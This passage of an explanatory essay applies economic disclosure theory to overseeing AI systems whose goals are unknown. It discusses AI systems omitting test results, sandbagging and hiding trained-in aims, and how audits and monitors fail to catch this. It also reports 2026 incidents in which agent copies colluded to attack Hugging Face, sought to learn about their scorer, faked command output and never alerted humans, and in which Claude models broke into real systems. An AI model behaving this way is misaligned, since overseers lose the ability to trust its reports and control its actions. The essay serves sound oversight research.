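Kartik and colleagues treat mandatory disclosure as the limiting case where concealment is infinitely costly. In practice, authorities can punish concealment only after they discover that there was something to report. In January 2015, the US road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. During those years, nobody outside the company could tell whether an unreported accident had led to a claim.

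Trial registration addresses this problem in medicine. Researchers enter a clinical trial in a public register before it begins and state what they plan to measure. If the results never appear, anyone can see that they are missing without guessing what the researchers wanted to find. But researchers who must report something may still be able to choose what to report.

Suppose the value of a treatment is the average of two measurements, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The researcher sees both and must report exactly one. A researcher who wants a high estimate reports the higher measurement, and one who wants a low estimate reports the lower. If readers know that the researcher wants a high estimate and see 0.8, they can infer that the other measurement is between 0 and 0.8. Averaged over possible reports, their squared error is a quarter of what it would be with no report.

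If the two motives are equally likely, a report of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being the higher measurement and a 20% chance of being the lower. The unreported measurement is therefore still equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the readers' expected squared error is twice as large as when they know the motive. Under the rule, the researcher can no longer stay silent about the treatment, but readers still learn nothing from the researcher's choice of what to leave out.

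Requiring the researcher to name one measurement in advance does not reduce this error, because readers again learn one measurement and nothing about the other. For readers who know the motive and correct for it fully, the requirement doubles the error, because they can no longer infer anything from the researcher's choice. It does protect readers who take reports at face value. If the researcher always reported the higher measurement, those readers would overestimate the treatment by about 0.08 on average. Only a rule that requires both measurements removes the error altogether.

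Even if every result must be published, senders can still choose which studies to run. Gentzkow and Kamenica study senders who choose experiments without knowing how they will turn out, when everyone will see the results. In one example, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half of patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy that drug only if it has more than a 50% chance of working well for them. Each company can run a test that shows which patients its drug would help.

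Each company sells to 25% of patients if neither tests its drug, and to 34% if both do. But a company that tests alone sells to only 20%, while its rival sells to 40%, because most patients learn that the tested drug would not work well for them, and half of those patients buy the other drug. Each company therefore sells more by not testing, whatever its rival does. Competition leaves patients with no information, although the companies would have tested both drugs if they had acted together.

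If each company can also test its rival's drug, however, each wants to do so, and full information becomes an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica show that competition is guaranteed not to reduce information, whatever the senders want, only if each sender can produce alone any evidence that all of them could produce together. A receiver who does not know what the senders want can therefore gain more by giving them access to the same tests than by adding senders who can each test only their own product.

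## Overseeing an AI system whose goals are unknown (2025–2026)

Economists developed the disclosure models for sellers, managers and expert advisers. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that reports on its own work, because its overseers may not know what its training led it to aim for. Saying that such a system "wants" an outcome means only that it acts in ways that tend to bring it about.

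When a company describes its own AI product, the direction of its bias is usually clear. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examined fact sheets in which vendors describe AI products to local governments, and concluded that vendors often have an incentive to showcase the product. A government that finds a gap in a fact sheet can therefore assume the worst, as Milgrom's buyer would. The paper still advises governments not to base technical evaluations on the sheets, and suggests adding independent audits, pilots and tests. If the AI system itself chooses what goes into a report, the overseer may not know which facts the system would rather leave out.

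### A report with missing results

Suppose an AI system attempts ten test tasks and writes a report on them for an overseer, who then decides how widely to deploy the system. If the system completed t tasks acceptably, the overseer wants to make it available to t tenths of the possible users. Every t from 0 to 10 is equally likely. The overseer knows there were ten tasks and can check any result in the report, but the system can leave results out.

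A system leaves out failures if its goal is to be deployed as widely as possible, and successes if its goal is to avoid deployment. The overseer thinks the two goals are equally likely. The table shows what happens under three ways of reading the missing results.

| How the overseer reads missing results | System that wants deployment | System that avoids deployment | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
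| As failures | Lists every success | Lists nothing and gets no users | 17.5 |
| As successes | Lists nothing and gets every user | Lists every failure | 17.5 |
| An empty report counts as 5 successes | Lists nothing if it has fewer than 5 | Lists nothing if it has more than 5 | 5 |

An overseer who saw no report would choose 5 and have an expected squared error of 10, so both simple rules are worse than ignoring the report. "Assume the worst" has no definite meaning here, because the interpretation that deters one system rewards the other. The third row is the equilibrium, and it leaves half of the error, as in the homeowner example with equal odds.

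In that equilibrium, the overseer can still interpret a one-sided report. Only a system that wants deployment would report successes alone, so the missing results must be failures. Likewise, if a report lists only failures, the missing results must be successes. But if the report is empty, the overseer cannot tell which kind of result the system is withholding.

A nearly complete report can also mislead if the system's aim is more modest. Suppose a report lists five successes and three failures but omits two results, so the true number of successes is 5, 6 or 7. A system with five successes could send this report by leaving out two failures, and a system with seven could send it by leaving out two successes. If both want six tenths of the users, are equally likely, and are the only systems that send this report, the overseer chooses six tenths and both systems get exactly what they want,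 like the paired engineers in Mezzetti's model.

The overseer may think that deploying an unreliable system does more harm than holding back a reliable one. If it gives errors toward too much deployment nine times the weight of errors toward too little, it treats an empty report as about 2.3 successes instead of 5. Systems that want deployment now send an empty report only if they have two successes or fewer, while systems that want to avoid it send one whenever they have three or more. About half of all systems still send an empty report.

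What counts as cautious also depends on the decision. Developers test whether a model could do something dangerous and use the results to choose safeguards. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that a model that hides its capabilities (sandbags) could reach users with too few safeguards. For this decision, a cautious overseer would assume that the model can do any dangerous task for which results are missing. The overseer can take both precautions, treating the system as too unreliable to deploy and too capable to leave unguarded. This limits the harm, but the overseer loses whatever use the system had, and a system trying to avoid deployment has no reason to disclose anything.

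A sandbagging system doesn't need to omit anything, because it can fail a task on purpose and truthfully report the failure. Evidence about ability, like the homeowner's receipts for improvements, therefore supports claims in only one direction. As in Wolinsky's model, a high score proves that a system can do the task, provided the system did not cheat, while a low score may come from a weak system or from a strong one that gains by looking weak.

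### Why refusing deployment is not always a threat

Refusing deployment is the overseer's nearest equivalent to the status quo in the Hidden Bias example. This deters a system that wants to be deployed from leaving out results, and the overseer will often be willing to do it. But refusal is the best possible outcome for a system that wants to avoid deployment. If the overseer never deploys a system whose report is incomplete, this system can get that outcome by leaving out a single result.

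The overseer could threaten a response that both systems dislike, such as retraining any system that sends an incomplete report. But a system may be hiding its successes because they would lead to retraining, for example to remove a dangerous ability. It then faces retraining whether or not it discloses, so the threat gives it no reason to disclose. Another system may have an aim that retraining would leave intact. To choose the right threat, the overseer would have to know something about the system's aims, which are unknown.

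The threat to retrain must also be credible. An overseer who finds one result missing may prefer not to retrain a system that is probably fine. A published rule could help if breaking it would damage the overseer's reputation, but the Hidden Bias example does not include reputational effects.

Unlike the appraiser, the overseer can also rerun the tests whose results the system left out. If this takes little effort and the system performs as it did the first time, neither kind of system gains by omitting results, and the overseer does not need to know the system's goals. This does not work if the system fails the tests on purpose.

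### Copies of one model are not independent senders

A second sender adds little if it has the same motive as the first. Copies of one model may well share an aim, which would give them reason to hide the same results.

An incident in July 2026 shows how far copies of a model can act together. AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimated that about 95% of the agents involved were instances of one research model and that most of the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The agents were working on many different tasks and were meant to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

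Many agents recognized that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human or otherwise reporting the attack, and none did. An overseer who had counted on one agent to expose another would have learned nothing. However, one agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. Copies can therefore differ in what they do, but much less than independent senders would.

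The same problem can affect AI systems that check other AI systems. METR had too many transcripts to read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, although instances of that model had taken part in the incident. METR did not notice the model lying in its analysis, but said it could not rule this out.

Overseers can try to create opposition by giving copies of a system conflicting assignments. In AI debate, competing agents argue before a judge who could not reliably assess their claims alone, much like the divorcing spouses who want opposite valuations of their house. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, note that many different arguments can support a correct verdict, which leaves the agents some choice about what else they convey. In debates with cross-examination, they found that an agent could disclose a substantial amount about a hidden variable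 and still perform acceptably on the task. Giving the cross-examiner a larger role reduced this freedom.

Two copies of the system may therefore argue for different answers while sharing an aim that matters to the overseer but has nothing to do with the question. Neither copy then gains by exposing that aim.

### Audits for hidden aims

Overseers could interpret a system's omissions if they knew the direction of its bias, but they would need to be fairly sure of it. In the homeowner model, an appraiser who is 80% sure of the motive still has 36% of the error of an appraiser with no information.

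Researchers test whether audits can provide this knowledge by planting hidden behaviors in models and asking others to find them. Taylor and colleagues based their study on the blinded auditing game in Marks and colleagues' 2025 paper, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. In the new game, a red team trained five models. Two performed worse than they could on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were benign. The red team also gave models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

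A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and inspect the models' internal activity, but not train the models. Of the five models, they correctly identified one as sandbagging, missed the other sandbagging model, and wrongly labelled all three benign ones as sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they found the one they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

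A benign model that fails a test because it lacks an ability can look like a model that is hiding that ability, much as Li and Liu's receiver suspected uninformed experts of withholding information.

The most useful technique in the game worked without identifying a motive. When Taylor and colleagues trained a sandbagging model on a single correct demonstration of a test task, it returned to full performance on that test. Demonstrations of other tasks did not work reliably, so the overseer needs a correct demonstration of the kind of task being tested. Benign models sometimes improved too, so improvement did not prove sandbagging, but an overseer who mainly needs to know what a model can do may not need that proof. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with a password are perhaps easier to restore than models that underperform because of a goal of their own.

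*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested audits on a larger scale. It used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favoring a country, and not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

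The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58% by using a second AI model to write many varied text openings for the audited model to continue, outside the usual chat format. Tools for examining a model's internal activity helped less, and one meant to steer models toward honesty reduced the success rate to 22%.

Success also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behavior. The best tool worked more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, especially when they had been trained more strongly not to confess. An overseer does not know how a real system acquired a hidden aim, so they cannot tell which of these success rates to expect.

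These figures probably overstate how well an audit would reveal the direction of a bias. Ten guesses may include two that point in opposite directions, and the overseer then has to choose between them. Every model in AuditBench also had a hidden behavior, so the success rates do not measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none. Such false positives were the auditors' most common mistake in Taylor and colleagues' game.

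### Training models to report on themselves

Senders in the Hidden Bias example could decline to prove their motive. Training a model to describe its own aims is closer to requiring disclosure, although the description does not prove to the overseer what those aims are.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the model answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. After training, they gave the model long tasks with a second goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though these cost far more, and told it to keep that goal secret.

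When questioned afterward, the original model always denied having a secret goal. The trained model almost always admitted it, and falsely claimed to have one in at most 1% of cases. Its answers scored 0.98 on a scale that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. But the share of the goal's details it revealed ranged from 28% to 100% across the four tasks. The overseer needs those details to interpret an omission, because an admission that the system has some hidden goal does not show which results it would leave out.

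The secret goals were written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to report what it had read. Li and colleagues did not test goals acquired through training, and their method did not make the model less likely to pursue its secret goal.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied behaviors that models had learned in training. They made hundreds of versions of one model, each with a known planted behavior, and trained one small add-on that makes any of these versions describe its own behavior. They could also attach the add-on to models that weren't used to train it. On AuditBench, an investigator with this tool succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method they tested. But Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58% for their own best tool, so the improvement may be small.

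Shenoy and colleagues also tested the add-on with a reconstruction of the model from Marks and colleagues' study. That model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this aim. With the add-on, it described 16 of its 52 planted behaviors, compared with two without it. But it never mentioned that it was trying to get high scores from the reward model. An overseer who knew this aim could predict what the model would hide in a new situation more easily than one who had only a list of separate habits.

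The add-on also gave a signal on Taylor and colleagues' two sandbagging models, which described themselves as sandbagging in 33% of answers, compared with about 16% for models that were not sandbagging. If an overseer thought there was a 10% chance that a model was sandbagging, one such answer would raise this to only about 19%. Asking many times would give a better estimate of the model's rate, but two models are too few to show what rate to expect from a sandbagging model. Shenoy and colleagues list false alarms as a major limitation, because models with the add-on often claim behaviors they do not have.

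### Two investigations of motive after the fact

Researchers who plant a behavior can check their methods against a known answer. METR had no known answer when it had to work out motives after the attack on Hugging Face. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another research organization, spent six days at OpenAI and had AI analysts go through the transcripts.

The analysts labeled every reason given in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 wanted to learn about or get access to the program that would score their work, and 89 wanted to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents or returning favors. The analysts judged that learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these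 labels carefully.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they had already found a way to produce the answers the test required. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained improperly. OpenAI was not running such a check. This belief explains why the agents tried to break into another company's systems to learn about the scorer, and why many of them were interested in altering their own records. An overseer who knew only that the agents wanted a passing score would not have known what they would try to hide, because what a system hides depends on what it believes as well as on what it wants.

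METR could not test its explanation on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident. Anthropic could rerun its Claude models for *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026. The assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

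In July, Anthropic attributed the first three incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight.

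The most detailed evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Anthropic showed other copies of the model what it had seen, one piece at a time, and they judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about only 1% of its actions. It could recognize the evidence, but its earlier decisions affected how it interpreted it.

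Anthropic then reran the model from points in the original transcript, changing the evidence about whether the internet was real. From one of these points, the model said the internet might be real in about 11% of runs without signs that it was, and in 88% with them. It still took the forbidden step in roughly 45% of runs either way. Telling the model plainly that the system was live stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated route instead.

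These reruns show what changed the model's behavior without relying on its own explanation, but they do not settle whether it sincerely believed in the simulation. When asked about harm, the model acknowledged it 27% of the time if told its answer was private and 13% of the time otherwise. Tools for reading its internal activity gave only weak hints that it had unspoken doubts.

The other cases show that similar actions can have different explanations. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model attacked much less often.

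### Where AI systems differ from the senders in the models

The most basic difference is that AI systems can state falsehoods, so an overseer can apply the disclosure results only to items they can check and has to treat everything else as cheap talk. Even records may be unreliable, and a system that can forge results does not need to omit any. METR found that agents had faked the output of a command in about 7% of transcripts, although all the cases it found were small tests.

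As in the earlier example, an expert who can prove nothing starts to exaggerate once the receiver knows which way the expert is biased. Overseers should therefore secure the evidence before they count on knowing the system's aim to help them.

In these models, the sender also has a fixed motive. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's behavior could change within a few steps. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier. If a system's aim varies between runs, an overseer who finds the direction of its bias once learns little about the next report.

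Unstable aims could help overseers if those aims varied independently from run to run. Several runs of one model would then be more like several independent senders, and one report might include what another left out. But the agents in the Hugging Face attack mostly moved in the same direction, so overseers should not assume that aims vary independently.

A system may also not know what it is leaving out. The skeptical inference deters silence only if the sender expects the receiver to draw it. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware in its reasoning that it was misleading anyone. If a system omits facts because its reasoning is biased, interpreting its silence more skeptically may not make it disclose more. The overseer can still correct for the bias if they know its direction, but they need evidence of how the system has behaved, since reasoning about incentives would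 not be enough.

Unlike the appraiser, overseers can keep complete records of what a system did, which gives the system less control over what they can see. But someone still has to find the important parts of those records. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that included the fourth incident. It later searched about 481 million, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged.

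If an AI system summarizes the records, the reader again faces the problem of omission. METR worried that its AI analysts had been too charitable about the agents' deception and had exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. METR therefore could not apply a single correction to everything the analysts reported.

Rerunning a system may be most useful for finding the direction of its bias. An overseer could give a system the same ten tasks twice, saying in the first run that good results will lead to wider deployment and in the second that they will prevent it. A system whose goal is deployment would leave out failures in the first run and successes in the second. A system whose goal is to avoid deployment would do the reverse. Unlike a human expert, the system can start the second run with no memory of the first.

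This comparison works only if the system believes what the overseer says about the consequences. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, two newer models took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about drawing conclusions from this result about their real-world behavior. A system that recognizes the overseer's comparison as a test could likewise send the same complete report both times, and still leave results out when deployment is really at stake.
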